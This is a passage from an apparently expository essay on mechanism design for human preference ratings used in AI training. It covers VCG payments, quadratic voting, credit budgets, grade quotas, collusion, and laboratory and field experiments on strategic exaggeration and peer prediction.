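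Each group then makes a VCG payment, which is calculated by counting the penalty as part of the other groups' total. This makes truthful reporting each group's best strategy, whatever the other groups report. If the company measures each reward with an error of at most ε, a group can gain no more than 2ε per member by misreporting its rewards.

They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second test, the groups cared about different qualities of a summary. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's preferences from its own. With payments, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case they show.

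The payments take a lot of computation to calculate, because the company has to know which model it would have trained without each group. That takes an extra training run per group, or 6,400 runs if every rater in a project like HelpSteer3 counts as a separate group. Sun and colleagues avoided full runs in their tests by choosing from a small set of blended models. They also suggest two shortcuts. The company can reuse versions of the model saved during the main run, which loses the strict guarantee of honesty, or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the company owing money to a group.

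Using a different payment formula can't avoid these charges. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common training methods, any two strategyproof payment rules differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

### Problems with charging raters

Most raters are workers who expect a wage, unlike hospitals that buy a model and expect a bill. A developer could set a wage that doesn't depend on the ratings and deduct the charge from it. Park and colleagues suggest something similar, or a tax if a government oversees the training. But the wage would have to cover the largest possible charge, and Lalley and Weyl's *Quadratic Voting* (2018) describes VCG payments as large and highly uncertain.

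The charge can also fall on the wrong person. In the earlier example, 99 raters each gained 1 from gossip about the hundredth, who lost 500. If these are dollars, VCG stops the gossip, but its subject has to pay $99 to compensate for the entertainment that the others lose. (The developer keeps the money.)

A contractor with no stake in the outcome values both answers at $0, so VCG gives them no reason even to read the answers. VCG elicits how much people would benefit from each answer, but it does nothing to make them judge facts carefully.

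Measuring benefits in money also favours the rich, who can offer more than others even when they care no more about the result. Wagner and Meir (2023), in *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism*, object more fundamentally that VCG subtracts a payment from a benefit, which makes no sense if people don't value the result in money, as Wagner and Meir think is likely for public goods. Their solution is for city budgets, where residents choose a tax level as well as how to spend the money. These choices reveal how residents weigh public services against cash, and under further assumptions the VCG-like payments become negligible in a large population. Chatbot raters make no such choice. Whitfill and Slocum did ask raters for amounts of money, but the payments were hypothetical, so raters could exaggerate without paying anything.

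Finally, small groups can easily cheat VCG. Suppose both supporters of A report $4. A wins $8 to $3, and it would still have won if either had stayed away, so neither pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same.

### Quadratic voting with money

Under *quadratic voting*, raters buy votes, and v votes on a question cost v². Suppose a rater gains u dollars if A wins instead of B, and thinks that each extra vote has a chance p of changing the result. One more vote is then worth p × u, and it costs about 2v to someone who already has v votes. The rater does best to buy votes until the two are equal, at

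v = p × u / 2.

If p is 10%, a rater with $20 at stake buys one vote, and a rater with $60 at stake buys three. Two supporters of A with $20 each therefore lose to one supporter of B with $60, as they should, since their combined stake is only $40. If one of A's supporters bought three votes instead of one, their cost would rise from $1 to $9, but their expected gain would be only $4.

Votes are proportional to intensity only if every rater has the same p. Lalley and Weyl prove that, on this assumption, a quadratic price is the only kind under which the option with the higher total benefit always wins. If v votes cost v³, people buy votes in proportion to the square root of their stake, and A wins the example 2 to 1.7. If v votes cost v to the power 1.5, people buy votes in proportion to the square of their stake, so one rater with $30 at stake would beat two with $20 each. As the price approaches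 a fixed amount per vote, the person with the strongest preference decides alone.

Lalley and Weyl's earlier paper, *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, first posted in 2014, shows that p is not the same for everyone. They assume that people's stakes are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows. When the average stake favours one side, a person with an extreme stake on the other side may buy enough votes to overturn the result single-handedly. Such extremists become rarer as the electorate grows, and nearly everyone else buys votes almost in proportion to their stake, so the expected loss of social welfare shrinks towards zero.

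Quadratic voting has a good equilibrium in large groups, but it isn't strategyproof, because the best number of votes to buy depends on what others do. The payments also become tiny. Suppose 6,400 raters are evenly balanced between two answers, A and B, and their stakes have a standard deviation of $1. By Lalley and Weyl's formula, someone who gains $1 if A wins and loses $1 if B wins would buy 0.05 votes for a quarter of a cent. The time needed to work out how much one cares would be worth more than that.

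Wealth also remains a problem, because a rich rater who would pay 100 times as much as another rater for the same result buys 100 times as many votes, though at 10,000 times the cost.

### A fixed budget of credits

A developer can remove the advantage of wealth by giving every rater the same number of credits. Suppose a rater has 100 credits to spend on two questions, and the true strengths of their preferences are 4 and 3. Voting in proportion to these strengths, they would cast 8 and 6 votes, which cost 64 and 36 credits. If a vote is equally likely to decide either question, this split also gives the rater the largest expected benefit.

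Now suppose the rater thinks that a vote is half as likely to decide the first question as the second. The rater then does best by splitting votes in proportion to strength times the chance of deciding the question. That ratio is 2 to 3, which gives about 5.5 votes on the first question and 8.3 on the second. The rater appears to care more about the second question, although the first matters more to them.

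A linear price of one credit per vote makes the distortion worse. Each credit does as much good as the last, so the rater puts all 100 on the question with the higher product of preference strength and the chance that a vote changes the outcome. That is the first question if the chances are equal, and the second if a vote is half as likely to change the outcome on the first. Either way, the developer learns nothing about the rater's preference on the other question.

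A budget therefore stops raters from giving everything the maximum, but it can't show how much they care overall. Someone with strengths of 40 and 30, or 0.4 and 0.3, would also cast 8 votes and 6. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2022) likewise note that when Californians in a study divided 100 points among four ballot proposals, the points showed intensity only relative to those four.

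This limits how much a budget can help a strongly affected minority. The subject of the gossip can cast at most 10 votes against it. If the other 99 raters spread their credits over equally important questions, including the gossip, their combined votes for it would fall below 10 only if each had about 9,800 questions. With money, the subject would buy about 500 times as many votes as each of the others and, if able to afford them, would win easily.

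Raters also still have a motive to shift credits towards close questions, even without an actual vote on each question. Suppose a chatbot gives each answer with the probability that its reward model implies. Raising the score gap slightly then changes the chatbot's behaviour about five and a half times as much when the gap is 0 as when it is 3. If the first question already has a gap of 3 and the second a gap of 0, the rater's best split is about 2.3 votes on the first and 9.7 on the second. A rater who detests dangerous medical advice may therefore spend few credits opposing it, because everyone else rejects it too.

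Casella and Sanchez considered paying people a bonus in proportion to the points they had put on proposals where their side won. They decided against it because people would have moved points to the least contested proposals.

### Storable votes

Alessandra Casella's *storable votes* also let people concentrate their influence, but casting several votes on one question uses up only that many votes, not the square of that number. In one version, each person gets a regular vote on every question and some bonus votes to use on any of them. Suppose the three raters have two bonus votes each. If the third rater uses both in favour of B while the others save theirs for questions they care about more, B wins by 3 to 2.

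*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* describes the theory for a committee that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions over several meetings. In equilibrium, members cast at least as many votes when they care more. The exact number is hard to calculate, which raises doubts about whether people could use the system well. For large elections, Casella and Sanchez cite a theoretical result that a single bonus vote is the best design. Under simplifying assumptions, each person should use it on the question that matters most to them. A developer using this design would learn which preference is each rater's strongest, but little about how much stronger it is than the others.

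### Quotas for grades

A developer can also fix how often each rater may use each grade. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposes a general rule of this kind, that reports must match the known distribution of people's preferences. For example, if 10% of preferences are strong, a rater with 100 comparisons must mark exactly ten answers as "much better".

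Exaggerating one preference then means understating another. Suppose a rater has one strong preference (3) and one weak one (1), and can use "much better" and "slightly better" once each. If "much better" carries three times the weight of "slightly better", honest grades are worth 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 to the rater, and swapped grades are worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. The rater gains from swapping only if the rating is more than three times as likely to matter on the question with the weak preference. Small differences in how likely ratings are to matter therefore distort coarse grades less than credits, because any such difference changes the best split of credits.

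Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked questions grows, the welfare lost to strategic behaviour becomes negligible. They also show that raters do best by being as truthful as the quota allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correct a bound in the original paper but confirm that the share of lies still shrinks to zero. An earlier version of the original paper, *The Linking of Collective Decisions and Efficiency*, adds that with more questions, a truthful strategy comes closer to guaranteeing a person the benefit they would get from efficient decisions.

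A quota requires many comparisons because it forces raters to give some false grades. If each preference has a 10% chance of being strong, a rater with 100 comparisons will typically have between 7 and 13 strong preferences but must report 10, a typical error of 3% of the grades. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error falls to 0.3%.

The theorem also requires that the questions be independent copies of the same problem and that the developer know how preferences are distributed. Real comparisons range from poems to drug doses, and raters can often guess which ones will divide people. Giving every rater the same quota also treats someone who feels strongly about half the questions exactly like someone who feels strongly about none.

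### Several options and colluding voters

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the first formal definition of quadratic voting with a fixed budget and several options. Each voter has B credits and can vote for or against each option, as long as the squares of their votes add up to no more than B. The option with the highest total wins.

Credits restrain exaggeration only if raters have other questions to spend them on. In Georgescu and colleagues' definition, leftover credits are worthless, so even someone who barely cares has no reason to save any. If there are only two options, every strategic voter spends the whole budget and the result is a majority vote. One argument for extending the good results for quadratic voting with money to credits is that, in a large electorate, each person would spend so little that any budget is enough.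 But people spend little when they can keep the money for something else, and these credits have no other use.

Georgescu and colleagues also compare quadratic voting with score voting, also called range voting. Both satisfy most of the criteria they examine, but under quadratic voting a voter can gain by rating another option above their favourite. Suppose the favourite can't win and the real contest is between a tolerable option and a terrible one. A voter with 100 credits can cast 7 votes for the tolerable option and 7 against the terrible one, which leaves only 2 credits for the favourite. Under score voting, the score given to one option doesn't limit the scores given to others, so the voter can give the favourite the top score too.

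They also find that adding a near-copy of a losing or winning option doesn't change the result, as long as the copy doesn't win. Their proof assumes that voters keep their votes for the existing options unchanged, which is strange when credits are limited. A voter who puts 100 credits on one option casts 10 votes for it, but a voter who splits those credits evenly between the option and a copy casts only about 7.1 votes for each.

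Their main concern is collusion. Because each extra vote costs more than the one before, voters save credits by spreading votes among themselves. Georgescu and colleagues look for deals that leave every option's total unchanged, cost nobody extra and save at least one person credits. They give two methods:

- Opponents can cancel their votes. If five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, the total is 3 and they spend 157 credits. Casting 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 gives the same total for 5 credits.
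- People with different priorities can trade. If one person casts 10 votes on one option and another casts 10 on a second, each can cast 5 on both instead. The totals stay the same and each person spends 50 credits, not 100. If they spend the savings as well, both totals rise from 10 to about 14.

The proposed defence is secret voting. If nobody can prove how they voted, partners can't trust each other to keep a deal. Georgescu and colleagues also cite Weyl's finding that a group must be large to do serious damage. For a population the size of California's, they give the square root of the number of voters as an example of a large enough group. Among 6,400 raters, that would be 80 people, which an online campaign could easily recruit. Secrecy also doesn't protect against one person who controls many accounts.

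They also prove that a computer can quickly check whether any voter could gain by changing their votes. The check requires everyone's true preferences, which a developer doesn't have.

### When each rater sees a different batch

These schemes usually assume that everyone votes on the same questions, but in a training project each rater sees a different selection of answer pairs, perhaps 25 out of tens of thousands.

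One advantage of random batches is that raters don't know how others have rated a pair, so they know less about where a vote would matter most. If all the pairs looked equally uncertain to them, they would have no motive to move credits from one pair to another.

But a budget also makes each rating depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose a rater has 100 credits to spend on 25 pairs, and their preference on one pair has a strength of 4. If the other 24 preferences have a strength of 1, an honest rater gives that pair 6.3 votes. If the other 24 have a strength of 10, the rater gives it 0.8. These differences would average out with hundreds of raters per pair, but HelpSteer3 had only three to five.

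Specialists make the problem worse because their batches differ systematically. A doctor who compares 25 pairs of medical answers and a poet who compares 25 pairs of poems would each cast about 2 votes per pair. The reward model would then learn that a better rhyme matters as much as a correct dose. Capturing such differences is much of the reason for collecting intensity ratings. Quotas have the same flaw, and random variation matters more in small batches. If 10% of preferences are strong, about 7% of raters with 25 pairs would have no strong preferences, but the quota would still require them to mark two or three answers as "much better".

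Larger and more varied batches would help, provided raters can see the whole batch before they spend any credits. Otherwise they have to guess whether a more important question is still to come. A developer could also include the same few questions in every batch and rescale each rater's votes so that those questions get the same total from everyone. But raters who understood this would put fewer credits on the shared questions to inflate all their other ratings.

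## Experiments on people who know their answers steer a system

The theory so far assumes that if raters know how a developer uses their ratings and care about the result, they will act on that knowledge. Researchers have tested whether people do so in bargaining games, a music player and laboratory votes.

### Training an AI to bargain

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Many people reject offers they find unfair, even though accepting any offer above zero would leave them with more money.

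In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people online respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. They told the other 103 participants nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), but both groups treated the fairer offers alike. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations on unfair offers, a small to medium effect.

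Rejecting an offer cost participants little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. The later session would pay 15%, so participants may have rejected low offers in order to face a more generous AI then.

The second experiment checked this by adding a group who trained an AI that only other people would encounter. These 107 participants rejected unfair offers as often as the 127 who trained an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more than the 101 people in the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Participants therefore gave up money to train an AI even when they would never encounter it, although Treiman and colleagues note that some may have hoped others would return the favour.

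*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. It again finds that people changed their behaviour whether or not they could benefit. When the researchers invited participants back to play again and told them their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI the first time kept up their changed behaviour.

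One weakness of the 2023 design is that only the training groups saw the webcam icon, so they may have insisted on fairness simply because they felt watched. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) offers some evidence against this explanation. Participants could agree to have their choices train an AI and could then read about how this would work. Most agreed, but most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. However, readers chose to read, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. In a second experiment, long and short explanations had similar effects.

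If raters behave the same way, a sentence in a consent form will change few ratings, and the developer will get a mix of ratings from people who are thinking about the model and people who are not.

### Self-interest, teaching and habit

People who reject $3 they would otherwise have accepted are acting as if they disliked the offer more than they do. They may have a selfish reason, or they may be *teaching*, overstating a reaction to get a lesson across. For example, a parent whose child runs into the road may act angrier than they feel. Similarly, a rater might mark a slightly unsafe answer "much worse" because they doubt the model will learn from anything milder.

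Raters' motives for exaggerating affect how they respond to an explanation of the training method. Suppose a developer tells raters that the model learns reliably from mild ratings and that stronger ratings change it more. A rater who exaggerates to teach the model can stop, because a mild rating is enough, but a selfish rater learns that exaggeration works.

In the experiments above, a fair AI could benefit the person training it, so selfishness and teaching often led to the same choice. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated these motives by having participants train an AI that would later respond to offers instead of making them. Someone who planned to make offers to this AI would gain by accepting low offers during training, both immediately and in the later session, when the AI would have learned to accept them too. Across three experiments,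 participants still rejected unfair offers.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. The result could also come from people who think carefully and decide that a fair AI is worth more than a few cents. Either way, it is evidence against selfish strategy as the main motive.

It is harder to tell whether participants were really teaching the AI. The researchers behind the five experiments did not ask them about their motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an announcement by Washington University in St. Louis. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggested that the task may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Participants also kept behaving the same way after there was no longer an AI to teach, which suggests habit. A rater who gets used to exaggerating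 on one project might likewise continue on another where it has no effect.

Accepting or rejecting is also a binary choice, so these experiments show that people will change their answers to influence an AI, but not how far they would shift a rating on a scale.

### Likes, skips and listening time

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave people more ways to respond. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions on a custom music player. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about what music people in general like.

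Before the second session, the experimenters told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and gave the rest no such information. The player actually picked songs at random in both sessions, so any differences came from what participants believed.

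Participants who heard about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who heard about listening time. This is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's summary gives 1.9. Relative to participants who received no information, the first group gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes and the second gave 3.0 fewer. The message about listening time didn't mention likes, but participants who heard it seem to have concluded that likes mattered less.

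The promise of personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. The effect on likes and dislikes was larger among people who often used services like Spotify (4.7 more) than among those who rarely did (1.5 more), perhaps because frequent users cared more about good recommendations.

However, someone who clicks "like" on twice as many songs may be sharing opinions they would otherwise have kept to themselves, rather than exaggerating. Listening time is closer to an intensity rating, because a listener can exaggerate by staying longer with good songs and leaving bad ones sooner. The spread of listening times was about a fifth larger among people who were told that listening time mattered than among those given no information, but the difference was not statistically significant.

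Cen and colleagues found that participants responded to information about the algorithm even when they thought they were helping to measure general taste. There was no clear sign that the information had more effect on those who expected to receive recommendations, as it should have if participants were mainly trying to improve their own. Raters of a shared chatbot are in a similar position to the participants measuring general taste, since they help to shape a product for everyone. So raters may adapt to what they hear about a training method even without a personal reward, either to be helpful or because they take the information as an instruction.

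In a survey afterwards, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions. Nearly half reported trying to steer the algorithms they use in everyday life. Some said they ignored things they liked so that a platform would not show them too many similar ones, which is a form of strategic understatement. These users wanted an algorithm that served them well and had no one working against them, whereas raters of a shared model may have to compete with people who want the opposite.

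### Votes on an average

Laboratory votes include that competition. They also let researchers measure exaggeration exactly, because the experimenter assigns each participant a favourite number and pays them more when the result is close to it. Theory predicts that most people will vote for the ends of the scale when the result is an average. But Marchese and Montefiori (2011) point out in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* that the available models give different predictions of how strong the bias will be.

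De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, tested strategic exaggeration with 168 students in Milan. In groups of 21, each student received a position from 0 to 20 and chose a number in the same range. The result was the average of the chosen numbers, and each student lost one point for every unit between the result and their position. The experimenters did not mention voting in the instructions.

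Over 25 rounds, about 44% of choices were at the end of the scale that theory predicts, and about 9% were honest. These figures exclude positions 0, 10 and 20, where the honest and strategic choices are the same. The remaining choices were neither, and some students voted for the middle of the scale or the opposite end. Knowing how positions were distributed in their group made no difference overall.

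Experience made a large difference. In the first five rounds, when students did not see the results, only about a quarter of choices were at the predicted end. Three blocks of five rounds followed, in which students kept the same position throughout a block and saw the result after every round. Among those who did not know how positions were distributed, the share of choices at the predicted end rose within each block:

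| Block with feedback | First two rounds | Last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 51% |
| Second | 39% | 60% |
| Third | 46% | 58% |

Among these students, the share fell back when they received a new position at the start of a new block. They seem to have learned partly the general rule and partly what worked from one position. Students who had taken a course in game theory exaggerated more.

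The stakes were small here too. Suppose a student's position is 14 and the other 20 votes average 10. An honest vote gives a result of 10.19, and a vote for 20 gives 10.48. Exaggerating gains the student 0.29 points, worth about 4 euro cents, and only if the experimenters draw that round for payment. Many students still exaggerated once they could see how the rule worked.

Students near the middle of the scale exaggerated least, although they had the most room to do so. About 23% of their choices were at the predicted end, compared with 58% for students near the ends. In the example, a student at 12 would gain 0.38 points by voting for 20, while a student at 18 would gain only 0.10. But the student at 12 risks pushing the result the wrong way, since the others might average 13, and for the student at 18, reporting 20 is only a slight exaggeration.

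If raters behave similarly, those with mild preferences will not all choose the strongest rating, so the ratings will still contain some information about intensity. This applies less to comparisons of two answers, where a rater knows which direction to exaggerate in.

### Medians and trimmed averages

De Sinopoli and colleagues also ran the game with 84 other students, using the median as the result. Honesty is then always a best choice, but only 19.6% of choices were honest, and that share did not grow with practice. In the blocks where students kept one position, between 48 and 61% of choices were dishonest and fell above the last result when the student wanted a higher number, or below it when the student wanted a lower one.

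Students probably kept exaggerating under the median rule because doing so often left the median unchanged, so they lost nothing by it and never learned to be honest. But these misreports can matter when many people make them, and the results varied much more from round to round than under averaging. So a developer who adopts a strategyproof rule can't assume that the individual ratings are honest.

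In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had participants vote on how to divide a fixed budget among several public projects. When the votes were averaged, participants voted as theory predicts if the best strategy was easy to see. Results were mixed when a version of the median was used instead.

A common compromise is to drop the most extreme ratings and average the rest. Figure skating has used this method, and NVIDIA's practice of keeping the three closest ratings resembles it. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that people still have a reason to exaggerate under this method. Unless the developer trims everything but the median, all participants except at most one report an end of the scale in equilibria where no group can gain by changing its reports together.

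Suppose five raters together set a level between 0 and 10. Three want 1 and two want 9. If the level is the average of their ratings, trimmed or not, the three report 0 and the two report 10. The table shows the results.

| Rule | Result if honest | Result if strategic | Distance for each rater who wants 1 | Distance for each rater who wants 9 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 19.0 |
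| Drop the highest and lowest | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 18.3 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

(The distances are for strategic raters.) Trimming removes one 0 and one 10, which leaves two 0s and one 10. This gives the majority more influence and moves the result further from the middle of the scale. NVIDIA's procedure would move it further still, because the three closest ratings would all be 0.

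Louis and colleagues tested these three rules in the laboratory with groups of five. As they predicted, more trimming moved the result away from the middle and towards the median participant's favourite. Participants who wanted levels near the ends of the scale reported somewhat more honestly as trimming increased, but not enough to reverse this effect. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raised the average payoff but lowered the smallest one.

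The table shows the same trade-off. Trimming reduces the total distance but leaves the two raters who want 9 worse off. If a rater's loss grew with the square of the distance, trimming would also raise the total loss, from 77 under the plain average to about 81 with the highest and lowest ratings dropped and 128 under the median.

### When people hold back

People manipulate much less often when doing so is risky. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, had 144 participants vote in committees of three. Each voter gave four options 4, 3, 2 and 1 points (the Borda count). One member of each committee knew the others' preferences, and the other two knew only their own.

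If everyone voted honestly, the informed voter's second choice won with 10 points, against 9 for the favourite and 8 for the third choice. The informed voter could make the favourite win by 9 to 8, and earn an extra €1.50, by cutting the second choice from 3 points to 1 and giving the worst option 3. But if another voter voted unexpectedly, the third choice might win, which would leave the informed voter €1.80 worse off than if the second choice had won.

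Only 11% of informed voters under one set of payoffs and 17% under another cast a vote that would have made their favourite win if the others had voted honestly. Under both sets, 47% instead put their second choice first, usually to avoid a worse result. In two other treatments, the informed voter also saw the others' actual votes before voting, so manipulating carried no risk. About half of those who could then get a better result by manipulating did so.

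Kube and Puppe regard this as an upper limit for real elections, which are more complicated. However, the students in Milan exceeded it with practice, under a rule that was easier to exploit. A rule that adds up strengths to choose between two answers is even easier to exploit, because a higher rating for the preferred answer can never make it lose.

Misreporting isn't always strategic. Kube and Puppe ran an extra treatment with 96 people who knew only their own preferences, and roughly a quarter still voted dishonestly. Some questionnaire answers suggested that people who had made the effort to come to a laboratory felt they should do something more interesting than report their preferences. An extreme rating alone is therefore weak evidence of strategy, and an experiment needs a comparison group to measure how much exaggeration is strategic.

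### From these experiments to chatbot raters

None of these experiments asked people to rate a chatbot's answers by intensity. No published experiment seems to compare the intensity ratings of people who know they are steering a deployed model with those of people who don't. Each study covers part of the situation. Treiman and colleagues' participants knew they were training an AI but had no scale to exaggerate on. The students in Milan had a scale and opponents, but their goals were numbers that an experimenter had assigned them.

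Feedback is probably the most important difference between the students and the contractors who compare AI answers. The students exaggerated about twice as often once they could see the result of each round. A contractor usually doesn't learn how one rating changed the model. The students' first five rounds, when about a quarter of choices were at the predicted end of the scale, may therefore be a better guide to contractors' behavior than the later rounds. An online campaign could make up for its members' lack of experience by telling them which ratings to give.

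Group size also matters, because each person in the laboratory groups of 3 to 21 members could see or calculate a real effect on the result. Among thousands of raters, a selfish person might not bother trying to steer the result. A person who wants to teach the model might still try, as participants did when they trained an AI for strangers. Those participants' choices, however, did not have to compete with thousands of others.

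A direct test would randomly assign raters to groups that all rate the same pairs of answers. One group would be told nothing about how its ratings are used, a second would be told that they train a deployed model, and a third would also be told that stronger ratings have more effect. If the effect were as large as in Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, about 120 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A fourth group, told that mild ratings are enough for the model to learn from, would help to distinguish teachers from selfish raters, because teachers should then choose milder ratings.

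## Experiments that test peer prediction

Peer prediction usually has uninformative equilibria as well as an honest one. Theory can't settle which equilibrium real people will choose, or whether payments can outweigh their stake in the result.

### The candy game

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), ran the first controlled online experiment on which equilibrium people choose, with 1,988 players. Each player played a child trick-or-treating at one of two types of house. M&M's make up 20% of the candies at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each player secretly received one candy from the same house and reported its kind to a clown, who couldn't check.

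In the first version, three players stayed together for 20 rounds. The clown compared each claim with that of one other player and paid as follows:

| Player's claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player with a gummy bear expects about 90 cents for saying so and 57 cents for lying. But if everyone always claims M&M's, everyone gets $1.50, well above the 91 cents that honest players average. (The final bonus was a player's average over all rounds.)

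Many players found the better-paid arrangement, in which all three always claimed M&M's. The share of games played this way rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% ended with everyone honest.

Gao and colleagues then tried to make it harder for players to agree on one candy. The second version paid $1.50 for any match, so neither candy was the obvious choice. Many groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. The third and fourth versions had four players and compared each player's claim with all the others. In the third, a player could gain by disagreeing with an otherwise unanimous group, and in the fourth, unanimity paid almost nothing.

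| Version | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Most common uninformative equilibrium at the end | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | All M&M's, 46% | About 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | All gummy bears, 36% | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Random claims, 11% | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | All M&M's, under 2% | None |

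The changes broke up the unanimous groups but did not make people honest. In the fourth version, where honesty paid more than three times as much as unanimity, only 16% of players were honest in every round. Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round.

This comparison favors flat pay. Naming a candy takes no effort, so players on flat pay had no reason to misreport it, whereas a rater on flat pay can save time by not reading. Kong and colleagues also object that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, which a developer would want to tell raters. The players also stayed in one group and saw a summary of the others' claims after every round, which made it easy to coordinate. Contractors who rate answers separately lack this help, although Gao and colleagues note that online workers constantly share information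 on forums.

### Promising that honesty pays

The Bayesian truth serum is much harder to explain than a table of payments, so most researchers don't explain it and just tell participants that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check, calls this the intimidation method. That claim is true only if the other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, so most of these experiments test whether people respond to a promise that honesty will earn the most.

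People often answer more honestly when they are told that honest answers will earn them more. In experiments that Lehmann describes, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and technical terms they recognised, and included some that did not exist. Participants who were promised more for honesty claimed to know fewer of the made-up items than participants on flat pay. When everyone also earned a small sum for each item they claimed to know, people on flat pay claimed more made-up items, but the promise almost entirely removed this effect.

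Another of their experiments asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People who had to hand over the money gave 44%. When the question was hypothetical, people said they would give 77%, but only 47% if they had heard the promise.

It is less clear whether the payments work without the promise. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec made no promise and only showed participants their scores after each answer. Participants claimed to know made-up items less often as the survey went on. But Frank and colleagues (2017), who paid people extra for reporting heads or high dice rolls, found that the promise reduced cheating and that showing scores added little.

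John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists about ten questionable research practices and promised some of them that truthful answers would earn larger donations to charity. The promise included a link to Prelec's original paper. Psychologists who received the promise admitted to slightly more. Nobody knows the true figures, but people have reasons to hide such conduct, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth.

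The promise doesn't always work so well. In a study by Barrage and Lee (2010), 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The promise lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and a plain warning about the bias worked just as well.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), by contrast, explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could first do an unpaid chore to see a marble from that box. People whose pay depended on their peers' answers did more chores, and so put in more effort, than people on flat pay, but they did fewer than people paid for guessing correctly.

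### Numbers and grades

In most of these tests, people chose between two answers, and fewer tests used a scale. Karger and colleagues (2021) had 1,284 people make forecasts. They told one group that the best way to earn money was to predict the forecasts of a panel with an outstanding record. This group was more accurate than people on flat pay and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on what happened. But, as Lehmann points out, participants could treat the panel's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Predicting ordinary peers might not have the same effect.

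Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used a version of the peer truth serum in a class where students graded each other's work, and the quality of the grades improved slightly. The researchers explained the scheme's basic features to the students, but Lehmann doubts that the students understood how it worked.

The experiment closest to intensity ratings of taste is a Warsaw study by Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022). Residents said how much they would pay for hypothetical new solar panels. They also decided how much of 1,000 zloty to give to reforestation, but their actual donation depended partly on the choices of people who had named a similar amount for solar panels. Someone who exaggerated their enthusiasm for the panels would therefore be grouped with generous donors and might give away more than they wanted.

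The scheme works only if people expect the two preferences to go together. Just 54% expected this, and 25% expected the opposite. Residents named higher amounts under the scheme than without it, and reported understanding the task less well. Nobody can tell which amounts were more honest.

### When the reports decide who gets money

Two field experiments in India gave participants a reason to want a particular result. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) recruited 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati. They put neighbours in groups of about five and asked each owner to assess everyone in the group, including themselves, on income, assets and expected profits.

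Half the groups heard that their answers were only for research. The others heard that whoever their group rated highest would get extra tickets in a lottery for a $100 grant. This incentive made people's assessments of their neighbours 30 to 34% less accurate, measured against what each owner had told surveyors earlier. People also tended to favour relatives and close friends.

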